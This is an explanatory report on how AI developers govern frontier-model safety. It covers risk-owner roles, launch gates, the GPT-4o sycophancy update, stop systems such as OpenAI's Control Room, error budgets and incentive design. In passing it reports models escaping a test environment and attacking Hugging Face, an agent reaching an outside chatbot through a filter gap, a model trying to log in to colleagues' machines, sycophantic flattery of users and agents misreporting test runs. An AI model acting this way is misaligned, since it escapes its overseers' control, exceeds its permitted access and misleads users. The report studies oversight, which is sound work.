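Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has an unusually wide job. The officer approves training and deployment decisions with the chief executive, oversees whether the company carries out its policy, receives reports of violations and tells the board about serious ones. This combines ownership with monitoring, because the officer helps approve launches and also checks that the company approves them properly. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan probably has more power to stop a launch than a hired risk officer would. But a chief science officer is close to the kind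 of executive the Code's condition excludes from monitoring, so Anthropic would need either a second executive to do the monitoring or a good argument for its arrangement.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reads the test results, judges whether the planned safeguards are adequate and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides and accepts any remaining risk. The OpenAI framework also lets leadership decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This is reasonable, since a group that could block a launch by failing to meet would have an unintended veto. The appointments are more worrying. Leadership picks the group's members and its chair, and members serve one-year terms, so leadership can drop an adviser who objects too often within months, without having to explain why.

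OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet California's law and the EU Code, devotes about a page to responsibility. It makes one OpenAI company responsible for complying with the California law and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for complying with the Code. The Irish company's board exercises oversight "for EU purposes". The page mentions continuing legal and compliance reviews but names no monitoring executive or internal auditor, and it refers readers to the older framework for details. The document is a public summary of what OpenAI tells the EU, so the full version may include more detail.

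Two OpenAI boards therefore have some claim to oversight. Under the older framework, the main board can reverse a launch decision, while the newer framework gives the Irish board oversight in the EU. Neither framework covers a case where OpenAI releases a model everywhere at once and only the Irish directors object.

Assurance at OpenAI has become more substantial since then. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), OpenAI announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and the right to publish. These assessors look mainly at models and safeguards. To do the job Schuett has in mind, they would also need to report to the board and examine how executives reached their decisions.

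Google DeepMind relies on councils. Its framework lists three, joined by "and/or", so an outsider can't tell from it which council has the last word if they disagree. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the company's chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council, so DeepMind, much like Anthropic, has chosen a leader with technical authority over one with more distance from research.

G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, comes closer on paper to separating safety governance from research. Its Frontier AI Governance Board consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel, none of whom runs research. Despite its name, the board is a committee of employees, so it can't provide the oversight that company directors would.

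Microsoft had an advantage because it was already a large listed company with an internal audit department. Its framework places decisions about frontier models under existing audit and board oversight. Its Office of Responsible AI sets rules for the whole company, and responsible-AI leads in the product divisions apply them.

### A separate safety team, or safety staff in every team

Managers at most AI companies disagree about whether to have a central safety team with its own head or to put safety specialists into the teams that build the models. Microsoft combines the two approaches.

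Safety specialists who work beside the engineers see problems early, when they are easy to fix, and the engineers can't dismiss them as outsiders who arrive at the end to block the work. A central team can compare risks across projects, keep its standards when one project is late, and give its members a manager whose success doesn't depend on the launch. But it can also become isolated, writing reports that product managers read just before release or not at all.

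OpenAI became the main test case in the summer of 2026. On 11 July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president. Stan described the change as part of a long series of safety departures and disbanded teams. Chen (2026) also reported, in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, that the new executive would be in charge of both teams.

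In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report as saying that responsibility went to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale. Constantin objected that no single team now had the whole picture.

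OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. A spokesperson told Constantin's publication that the company had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. All reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin noted that the two sides agreed that OpenAI had assigned work to senior staff in existing teams, and admitted that the publication should have asked OpenAI for comment before running the article.

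The disagreement is partly about whether three leaders with a common boss still count as a team. OpenAI's reply answers part of the criticism, since Jain can combine the three leaders' views. The reply is also sensible, because a biologist and a hacker need different tests and outside contacts.

The critics' worry is strongest for dangers that span several subjects. Weeks before the reported change, OpenAI's own models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The incident was a cyberattack, a containment failure and a failure of the models' behaviour, and it isn't obvious which of the three leaders would be responsible for the next one. But the old Preparedness team still existed at the time, so having a central team evidently didn't guarantee that someone would recognise the whole problem in time.

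The EU Code suggests a better way to look at the dispute because it calls for both specialists in product and research teams, who help the risk owners, and a separate executive, who monitors those owners. Spreading the specialists across teams is harmless and often helpful, but moving the monitors into the teams they monitor removes the second line, even if their job titles stay the same.

Which of these OpenAI did depends on Jain's position. If Jain reports directly to the chief executive and has no research targets, the company still has a separate monitor. If Jain reports to the vice president described in July, who runs both research and safety, the arrangement fails the Code's condition unless another executive does the monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* provides some evidence for the second possibility. It reports that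 Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, explained OpenAI's new safety requirements to reporters in August, though a briefing is weak evidence of who can overrule whom.

OpenAI was changing its rules at the same time as its staff. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had decided to rewrite its Preparedness Framework after a model called Astra came near the framework's critical threshold for cyber abilities. The Safety Advisory Group is separate from the Preparedness team, so the reorganisation did not abolish it, though a rewrite could change its powers. The May framework lists a Head of Preparedness and a Head of Safety Systems among those who may propose changes to it, but OpenAI's August statement mentioned neither title. When a company reorganises its staff, someone has to check that each post named in its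 policies is still filled.

### The White House deadlines

In the United States, the government has started to ask for safety teams and auditors too. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines are for carrying out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

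Companies have to hire their auditors a month before anyone has to specify the minimum controls the auditors should look for. An auditor can use January to learn how a company works, but if the standards come late or lack detail, each company could settle with its own auditor what counts as adequate.

A promise to have a safety team also doesn't resolve the issues that caused trouble at OpenAI. A company could meet the deadline with a safety team of five people who report to the head of product. The standards would be much more useful if they required the team's leader to be independent of research and product, and required the auditors to report to the board.

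### A late result, one day before launch

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model at 9 a.m. on Wednesday. The developer's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that can complete at least six of ten simulated break-ins to computer networks. The model completed four in the official test. At 3 p.m. on Tuesday, an evaluator who has repeated the test with a longer time limit finds that the model completed seven.

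Suppose first that the company has assigned the roles clearly. The launch record lists the head of product as risk owner and the chief risk officer as monitor, with a deputy for each. It also includes a rule that any result over a threshold puts the launch on hold until the owner and monitor have each recorded a view. The evaluator sends both the raw results at 3:20 and doesn't have to persuade anyone, because the hold is already in force. The head of product warns the sales team. The chief risk officer asks a second evaluator to check the scoring and run the test again.

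By 10 p.m. they know that one of the seven successes was a scoring error, and the second run gives six. The head of product wants to go ahead with the ordinary safeguards, arguing that with only ten tasks, chance could easily move the score by one or two. The chief risk officer replies that chance could equally have lowered the score, and that the company should assume a model has crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out. In its May framework, OpenAI says it has done this with some of its models. Because they disagree, under the rules in the record the decision goes to the chief executive that night and a note goes to the chair of the board's risk committee. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar fast track, in which the Safety Advisory Group handles a report urgently and its chair coordinates with leadership.

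The chief executive releases the model on Wednesday to 40 customers the company has already vetted, and delays the general release until the extra safeguards are working, which takes nine days. The decision could still be a mistake, but others can see who made it and examine the reasons.

Now suppose the company's policy is only that safety is everyone's responsibility and that the product and safety teams work together on launches. The evaluator tells a team lead at 3:20, and the team lead posts the result in a discussion channel with 140 members. The product manager assumes the safety staff will object if it matters. The cyber specialist thinks it matters but believes the decision belongs to the product team, and writes "worth a look before we ship". The head of safety left in the spring, and the three specialists who share the job each cover one subject. One of them wonders whether a longer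 time limit makes this a question about the model's autonomy, which is the area of a colleague who is on a flight.

The release goes ahead automatically at 9 a.m. because nobody has cancelled it. When the board asks a month later who accepted the risk, nobody can name a person. Eleven people saw the result and most of them acted on it, but none of them approved the launch after seeing it.

Internal audit at the first company also reviews its launch a month later. The process worked, but the auditor notices that the record still lists a deputy chief risk officer who left in August. If the chief risk officer had been the one on a flight, the evaluator's message would have gone to a closed account. The auditor reports this to the board's risk committee, which asks the company to name a new deputy by the end of the week.

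## How training and release decisions are checked

In the first version of that story, the evaluator didn't have to persuade anyone, because the company had already decided that a score over the threshold puts a launch on hold. Rules like this change what a company counts as a finished model. Many software teams keep a "definition of done", a list of what has to be true before work counts as complete. If the list covers only benchmark scores, speed and cost, the safety review starts when the model already looks finished, so the review looks like a delay. Adding the safety tests to the list means that a model with a doubtful test result is unfinished, just like a model that crashes, and the schedule has to leave time to fix it.

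### Hazard analysis before training

Safety engineers start with the losses that an organisation refuses to accept. As Kroll and colleagues describe the method, the engineers then look for hazards, which are conditions that could lead to one of those losses but haven't yet. They redesign the system to remove each hazard or, if they can't, add controls that bring the system back to normal.

Suppose a team plans to train an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to write and run code. One unacceptable loss is that the agent breaks into another company's computers. The hazard is that the agent can send data out of its training environment. The team could control this hazard with a network filter, or remove it by training without a live internet connection. Removing it is safer because a filter has to cover every route out, including routes the team hasn't thought of. Stan (2026) reports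 in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an OpenAI agent used a gap in a filter to send questions to an outside chatbot in September 2026.

The analysis also has to cover combinations of changes. Kroll and colleagues stress that accidents can happen even when every component works as its designers intended. A team that has tested five changes to its training process one at a time still doesn't know what effect they will have together.

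Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of this work before the final training run, partly because it is less of a burden then. During planning, a team can drop a risky training method by editing the plan, but after the run it has to justify discarding an expensive model. Tests also take time to build, and a company that discovers in launch week that it needs a new one will probably launch without it.

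A hazard analysis can only find dangers that its participants imagine. Kroll and colleagues observe that designers often underestimate what their system can do. The checks before release therefore need to allow for dangers that nobody listed.

### Why the criteria have to come first

A launch gate is a point that a model may not pass until it meets stated conditions and a named person approves. The UK government's early guide for developers, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, describes companies setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific safeguards at each one, and being ready to pause if the safeguards aren't in place. OpenAI took a similar approach in its 2025 Preparedness Framework, promising not to release a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the promise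 also covers development, even if the company has no plans to release the model.

The main reason to fix the conditions early is that people can agree on a sensible threshold fairly easily while nobody knows whose project it will delay. Once a model scores just over the threshold, the people who want to launch have a reason to look for faults in it, and they will usually find some, because every test has faults.

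Without a condition agreed in advance, the company has to argue about each concern from scratch, usually under deadline pressure. Even if it makes the right decision nine times out of ten, it has only about a 35% chance of getting ten launches in a row right, assuming each launch raises one well-founded concern.

Agreeing on a condition beforehand also puts the burden of proof on the product manager, who has to show that the model meets the condition. Without a condition, an engineer who has a doubt must show that the model is dangerous, perhaps in an afternoon and with incomplete evidence.

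Many published conditions are too loose to settle a release decision in advance. When OpenAI promises to reduce risks "sufficiently", someone still has to decide in launch week how much is sufficient. A tighter condition might require that outside testers get two weeks with the model and are unable to obtain working instructions for a named kind of attack. An inconclusive result would mean the condition was not met.

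Conditions fixed in advance can be wrong, so a company needs a way to correct them. It could let staff tighten a condition at any time but loosen it only from the next model onwards. A product manager would then gain nothing by arguing for a looser threshold the week before a launch.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A longer post-mortem published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update got through review.

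The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, newer data and users' feedback. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI trained the model to produce answers that score higher on several reward signals, and one change added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

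OpenAI then put the update through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of questions | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | How the model felt in practice | Some testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Nothing about sycophancy, which had no test |
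| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model, but none of that work was part of the release process. No one had told the hands-on testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style.

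OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" when its scores were good. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later said this was the wrong call.

OpenAI gave the user trial far too much weight. Users tend to like a model that flatters them, so a good result was likely whether or not the update was sycophantic. The testers' unease was vague, but it was the only sign of the fault. OpenAI also made the testers justify a delay, without requiring anyone to show that the update was free of problems the tests didn't cover.

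This is easier to judge in hindsight. Expert testers may feel that something is off about many harmless updates, and OpenAI doesn't say how often they do. If they object to half of all updates, a company can't cancel a launch each time. But it could agree in advance to delay a launch by two days whenever two testers report unease they can't explain, so that somebody can look for the cause. In this case, such a delay would have done little harm. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was obvious from early use. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

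The company changed several of its release rules:

- It would treat hallucination (stating false things as fact), deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to block on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when user trials look good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
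- Even for small updates, it would publish an explanation of known limitations.

The first change matters most, because it settles in advance the argument that the testers lost in April. Someone still has to judge how much unease is enough. Willison (2025), a software developer, had called the first statement "relatively thin" but compared the longer one to a good post-mortem of a software outage.

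OpenAI has since added at least some of the missing tests. Its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's safety testing, lists a sycophancy score of 0.052, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI had also used scores of this kind to train GPT-5, so the result is less convincing than one from a test unrelated to the training. In October 2025 the company said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It is harder to tell whether a tester's unexplained doubt has delayed a launch since then, because delays usually leave little public trace.

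### OpenAI's procedures of November 2026

All four checks on the GPT-4o update came between training and release. That is too late for a model that can break into computer networks, since it could do damage during training or while only the company's staff are using it. After a series of such incidents, OpenAI set out procedures for the whole life of a model in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026.

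OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to customers, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The review before staff use is more important than it may seem. Giving staff a capable agent is already a launch, because they may give it access to the company's code and internal systems.

During research, OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to keep testing the containment. If the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet, it automatically stops the job, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

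OpenAI has also introduced written safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that the risk of some activity is acceptable. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model can't affect anything outside its training environment. Smaller claims would support it, such as that no network route leads out and that monitors would notice an attempt to find one. Each would come with evidence, such as a record of attacks on the environment and how many the monitors caught.

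A safety case is better than a list of passed tests at exposing missing tests, because its writers have to argue that the evidence covers the claim. If OpenAI's staff had written one for the GPT-4o update, claiming that the new model would be good for users, they would have had to explain why users' approval was evidence for that claim, and a sceptical reader might have noticed that it wasn't.

AI safety cases are still much weaker than those for aircraft or nuclear plants. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should not continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward signals) without structured safety documentation. But it describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted. Evidence about last month's version of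 a model may not hold for this month's, so developers have to keep revising the case while training continues.

### Alarms and stops

If nobody reacts, work continues after an alarm but halts after a stop. Companies often describe a warning system, which is only an alarm, as if it could stop an accident.

Some procedures stop work if a reported problem isn't solved within a set time. In Toyota's car factories, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader. If the leader can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation, the line stops. The worker has stop authority, the recognised right to halt work on safety grounds without first persuading anyone.

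The argument for giving fairly junior staff this authority is that a needless stop usually costs much less than failing to make a necessary one. If halting a training run for a few hours costs $100,000 and might prevent a $50 million incident, halting is worth it when the chance of that incident is above 0.2%. An engineer on call at 2 a.m. won't do this calculation and may worry about looking foolish, so the company should do it in advance and tell staff to stop when in doubt. It can then require a senior person's approval to restart.

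OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule the company adopted in August 2026. A likely violation of a critical security boundary sends an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The rule rightly puts the burden of proof on continuing, but it still relies on someone to carry out the pause.

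Stan reports that when the agent reached the outside chatbot the following month, about 12 minutes passed between its first answered question and an alert. Someone on duty confirmed seeing the alert within another three minutes. An automatic stop should then have halted the training, but it failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the alert was one of the urgent ones, that was about five times as long as the August rule allowed.

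OpenAI has since built a more dependable way to stop its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs involving its models and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The Chinese news site Ifeng explains the steps in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it either raises an alert or pauses the job by sending the job's ID to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly before checking again, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it.

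If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests until Control Room is working again, so an agent can't escape the stop by disabling it. But a fault in this one system can halt all of OpenAI's frontier research, and engineers with a deadline will be tempted to build a way around it.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor triggers the stop. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep running for an hour before the halt began, and the halt itself would take about 1% of the total time. OpenAI would gain more by letting monitors stop the riskiest jobs automatically than by making the halt faster. The automatic stop for models that reach the internet does this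 for one kind of event.

Automatic stops also have drawbacks, which is why companies don't use them for everything. If monitors examine a million actions a day and wrongly stop one in 10,000, they will interrupt work 100 times a day, and staff will soon ask for a less sensitive monitor. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that it added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

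### Learning from near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. For example, an agent found a way out of its training environment and used it to question a chatbot. A more dangerous agent could have used the same gap for an attack. A useful review therefore grades an event by the harm it could have caused, and leads to a change in a test, gate or safeguard so that the next team doesn't meet the same problem.

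In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases of models behaving in ways it didn't intend. It also published six reports on cases from the previous six months. Other developers can use these reports to look for the same faults in their own models.

Old near misses can also serve as tests. After pausing staff use of one model, OpenAI retested it with new safeguards in a small set of situations where it had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines, and failed. A reviewer could reasonably call this minor because of the outcome, but might rate it as more serious if grading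 what the model attempted. Replaying old cases also does little to uncover new kinds of misbehaviour, so it can't replace the search for them.

### Error budgets

Some failures are too common to justify stopping work each time. Software companies can handle these with an error budget, a method that Google's reliability engineers made popular. A company sets a target for a service, such as working 99.9% of the time, which allows 43.2 minutes of failure in 30 days. Developers can launch new features while some of this budget is left. Once failures have used it up, developers can release only urgent fixes until the service is back within its target.

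The budget replaces a recurring argument between developers, who want to release features, and operations staff, who want a stable service. The two groups agree on the target once, and after that they only have to count how much of the budget has been used.

An AI developer could adapt the idea for agents, as in this example with invented numbers. The company allows one serious unapproved action, such as deleting a customer's files without asking, for every 10,000 tasks. Its agents do 2 million tasks a month, so the monthly budget is 200. By day 12 the company has counted 150, or 12.5 a day, and at that rate the budget will run out on day 16. The head of product can slow down releases now or wait for the freeze. During the freeze, customers get no new model versions, agents get no new permissions, and engineers work on the causes.

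The count includes only the serious actions that the monitors detect. If they miss half, a count of 200 means that about 400 took place. A team that improves its monitoring will also seem to get worse because it detects more, so the company should reset the budget when the monitoring changes. A budget set as a rate also allows more serious actions as the number of tasks grows. At 20 million tasks a month, the same rate would allow 2,000, so a fast-growing company also needs a limit on the total.

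An error budget doesn't suit harms that must never happen. It allows 200 events, which is reasonable for deleted files that the customer can restore but not for help with a biological weapon. A company also can't show by counting that such an event is rare enough. To be 95% confident that it happens less than once in 100 million tasks, the company would need to see about 300 million tasks without a case, which would take twelve and a half years at 2 million tasks a month. For these harms, a developer has to rely on removing hazards, setting strict launch gates, and treating the first near miss as a reason to stop.

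### Whether this is only box-ticking

People who have worked in large organisations often suspect that procedures like these turn into paperwork. Kroll and colleagues count among the hazards that lead to disasters symbolic compliance, which means going through the motions of risk management as an end in itself.

Boeing's 737 MAX 8 is an example of how business pressure weakens safety work. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker aircraft. The subsystem differed in important ways in the new plane, and nobody told the pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for more than a year. Boeing's evidence looked like what a regulator would want, but it was about a different aircraft. An AI developer could make the same mistake by supporting a safety case with tests of the previous model.

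The GPT-4o update also went through a respectable set of checks. More checks of the same kind would not have helped, and neither would removing formal checks. OpenAI had no rule for weighing testers' impressions, so its managers used their judgement and favoured the numbers. The process lacked a test for the actual hazard and a rule requiring managers to give weight to testers' doubts.

Companies sometimes appoint an official critic to keep a review honest, but Kroll and colleagues warn that this often disappoints. In experiments, assigned devil's advocates have had limited effect when their dissent wasn't genuine or when the group saw it as a formality. A developer would do better to find the evaluator most worried about the model and give that person the safety case and raw results two weeks before the decision. The evaluator's objections should then reach the decision-maker unedited.

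A company can also test its checks by trying to beat them. Engineers could train a version of a model to be sycophantic, or give it some other known fault, and submit it for release without telling the reviewers. If it passes, the company has found a weakness in its review that signed paperwork would not have revealed. A manager can likewise order a halt to a real training run without warning and time how long it takes. Stan reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order in September 2026 asking officials to work towards a shutdown mechanism for the most advanced models, with regular tests.

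If twenty launches in a row have passed every gate without delays or changes, the models may have been fine or the reviewers may not have been checking carefully. Trials with planted faults can help show which. The company should also be willing to shorten the process. The release checklist should list the hazard each item guards against, and the company should remove any item for which nobody can identify one. Time spent filling in forms leaves reviewers less time to listen to a tester who thinks the model feels slightly off.

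## What is rewarded: pay, promotion and recognition

An engineer who spends two days finding out why a model behaves slightly oddly has two fewer days to improve its coding scores. If bonuses, promotions and praise depend mostly on those scores, the investigation hurts the engineer's own pay and career. Staff who care about safety will sometimes accept that. But people who concentrate on the scores will be promoted faster and will be the managers after a few years.

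### Why a bonus for one task can reduce another

Many employers pay fixed wages when they could pay for results. Economists used to explain this by saying that results depend partly on luck and most employees dislike unpredictable pay. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave a further explanation, which holds even when employers can measure output well and staff respond strongly to bonuses. Most jobs combine several tasks, and an employer can measure some much better than others. A bonus for the well-measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, might neglect whatever the tests left out.

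A simple version of the model has one engineer and two tasks. The engineer puts effort e₁ into making a model more capable and e₂ into making it safer. The company can measure capability and pays a bonus of b for each unit of e₁. It can't measure safety effort, so the engineer does that work only out of personal motivation, worth m per unit. The cost of the effort to the engineer is:

½(e₁² + e₂²) + θe₁e₂

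The number θ, between 0 and 1, describes how much the tasks compete. If it is above zero, working harder on one makes work on the other more tiring. The engineer chooses the two efforts to make be₁ + me₂, minus the cost, as large as possible. At the best choice, a little more of either effort costs exactly what it brings in:

b = e₁ + θe₂
m = e₂ + θe₁

Solving these two equations gives the following, as long as both efforts are positive:

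e₁ = (b − θm)/(1 − θ²)
e₂ = (m − θb)/(1 − θ²)

The bonus has a minus sign in the formula for safety effort, so raising it makes the engineer do less safety work. With θ = 0.5 and m = 0.4, the results are:

| Bonus rate (b) | Capability effort (e₁) | Safety effort (e₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 |

At the highest bonus rate, the engineer cares about safety exactly as much as before but does no safety work. A company that looked only at capability would consider the higher bonus a great success, because the effort the company could see had doubled.

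The best bonus for the company depends on how much safety work is worth to it. Suppose a unit of capability effort is worth 1, and total pay has to compensate the engineer for their effort. If the tasks didn't compete, the best bonus rate would also be 1. With θ = 0.5 and safety effort worth 1.4 a unit, the best rate falls to 0.5. If safety effort is worth 2 a unit, the company does best to pay a fixed wage with no capability bonus, even though it can measure capability perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain fixed wages of this kind.

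The numbers depend on assumptions that could be wrong for an AI developer. The model leaves out luck, and it treats motivation as fixed, whereas a company known for large bonuses may attract people who care mostly about bonuses. Without a bonus, the engineer in the model does no capability work, but many real researchers enjoy it and would do plenty. The model also assumes that the two tasks compete, but sometimes they help each other. An engineer who stops a coding agent from lying about having run its tests makes it both safer and more useful, so a capability bonus would encourage that safety work.

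Experiments give the theory some support. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018), Hong and colleagues offered Chinese factory workers a bonus for quantity and hired inspectors to check quality without the workers' knowledge. The workers produced more but at lower quality, though the effect was statistically significant only among those whose base pay was a flat rate. Workers already paid by the piece had presumably made much of that trade-off before the bonus. Factory work is very different from AI research, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

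### What a company can change

The most direct remedy is to reduce the capability bonus, but cash is only part of the total reward for capability (b). Promotion, shares and the prestige of having built a famous model also count, so a company could abolish its bonuses for benchmark scores and leave the total almost unchanged.

A second approach is to keep the bonus but pay it only to people who have done a minimum of safety work. In the example, suppose the company offers the high rate of 0.8 to engineers whose safety effort reaches at least 0.2. The engineer does exactly 0.2, and capability effort falls only from 0.80 to 0.70. Cutting the rate to 0.5 would achieve the same safety effort but reduce capability effort to 0.40. The condition looks much better for capability work, but someone must be able to check the minimum, and the engineer has no reason to exceed it. Anyone who falls just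 short also loses the whole bonus, which encourages false reporting. If a $200,000 bonus depends on having no overdue safety actions, some managers will close the actions without fixing anything.

The company can also assign capability and safety work to different people. If one person does only capability work at a rate of 0.8 and another does only safety work out of the same personal motivation, their efforts are 0.80 and 0.40, but the company has to pay two salaries. Banks use a version of this for risk staff. After the 2008 crisis, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, set out the principle that banks should pay these staff independently of the business areas they oversee. An AI developer should do the same for evaluators and for the executive who monitors risk, because an evaluator whose bonus depends on launches has a stake in the test result.

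Dividing the work between safety specialists and engineers has a limit, because the specialists still need engineers to give them data, fix the problems they find and report any odd behaviour seen in training. If the engineers' bonuses reward only capability, this help takes time away from the work that earns them a bonus.

Finally, the company can look for better measures of safety work and pay for results on them as well. But any measure covers only part of safety, and paying for that part can draw effort away from the rest, which is the original problem again. Ren and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that scores on many AI safety benchmarks closely track a model's general capability, so a team could earn a bonus for such a score by training a more capable model.

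### Microsoft's bonuses for security

In cybersecurity, as in AI safety, successful prevention goes unnoticed. In April 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, criticised Microsoft after foreign hackers compromised federal agencies. According to The Stack's *Microsoft unleashes new deputy CISOs, promises 100 changes*, the panel blamed a culture that gave too little priority to security investment and risk management.

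Microsoft responded in May with *Security above all else* (2024), which promised to put security ahead of every other feature, consider it in hiring, and base part of senior leaders' pay on progress towards security milestones. A spokesperson declined to give CFO Dive details of the pay plan, but Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, provided them when he appeared before Congress in June. HR Brew's *Why Microsoft is tying performance and compensation to cybersecurity efforts* (2024) reports that from 1 July cybersecurity would make up one-third of the individual performance evaluation used to set each senior leader's bonus. Security would also become part of other employees' performance reviews.

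Jen Easterly, who then led the US government's cybersecurity agency, welcomed the plan. She said that how a company allocates pay is a "symbol of what you really prioritize", Cybersecurity Dive reported. Staff can learn a company's actual priorities from its pay decisions, even when the amounts are modest.

Making security one-third of a leader's individual evaluation may have little effect on total pay. If individual performance determines 30% of the bonus and the company's financial results determine the rest, security determines only 10% of the bonus, which may itself be a small part of the leader's pay. For the year that ended in June 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to take the security failures into account, and the company's proxy statement shows a cash bonus of $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. The cut equaled about 7% of his total pay,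 which still rose by 63% to $79.1 million, mostly in stock.

In September 2024, Microsoft said it had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to its security programme and made security a priority in every employee's review. By April 2025, it counted five of the programme's 28 objectives as nearly complete and reported significant progress on another 11. Three months later, attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after the company's first fix failed to close them completely.

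One bad incident doesn't show that the programme failed, since a company with so many products will have some every year. The progress reports don't show that the pay plan worked either, because Microsoft chose the objectives and graded itself. It was also under heavy pressure from the US government, one of its largest customers, and might have assigned the same 34,000 engineers without changing anyone's bonus. The case does show that a large software company can put security into pay and reviews within a few months of deciding to, so an AI developer would find it hard to argue that this is impractical.

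### BP, Transocean and the wrong measure

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured about 180. A panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker examined all five of BP's US refineries. Its 2007 report, usually called the Baker report, found that BP had taken falling injury rates as a sign that its process safety was acceptable. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks. Injury rates mostly count falls, cuts and strains, which have different causes, so a refinery can get better at preventing them while its pressure-relief equipment decays.

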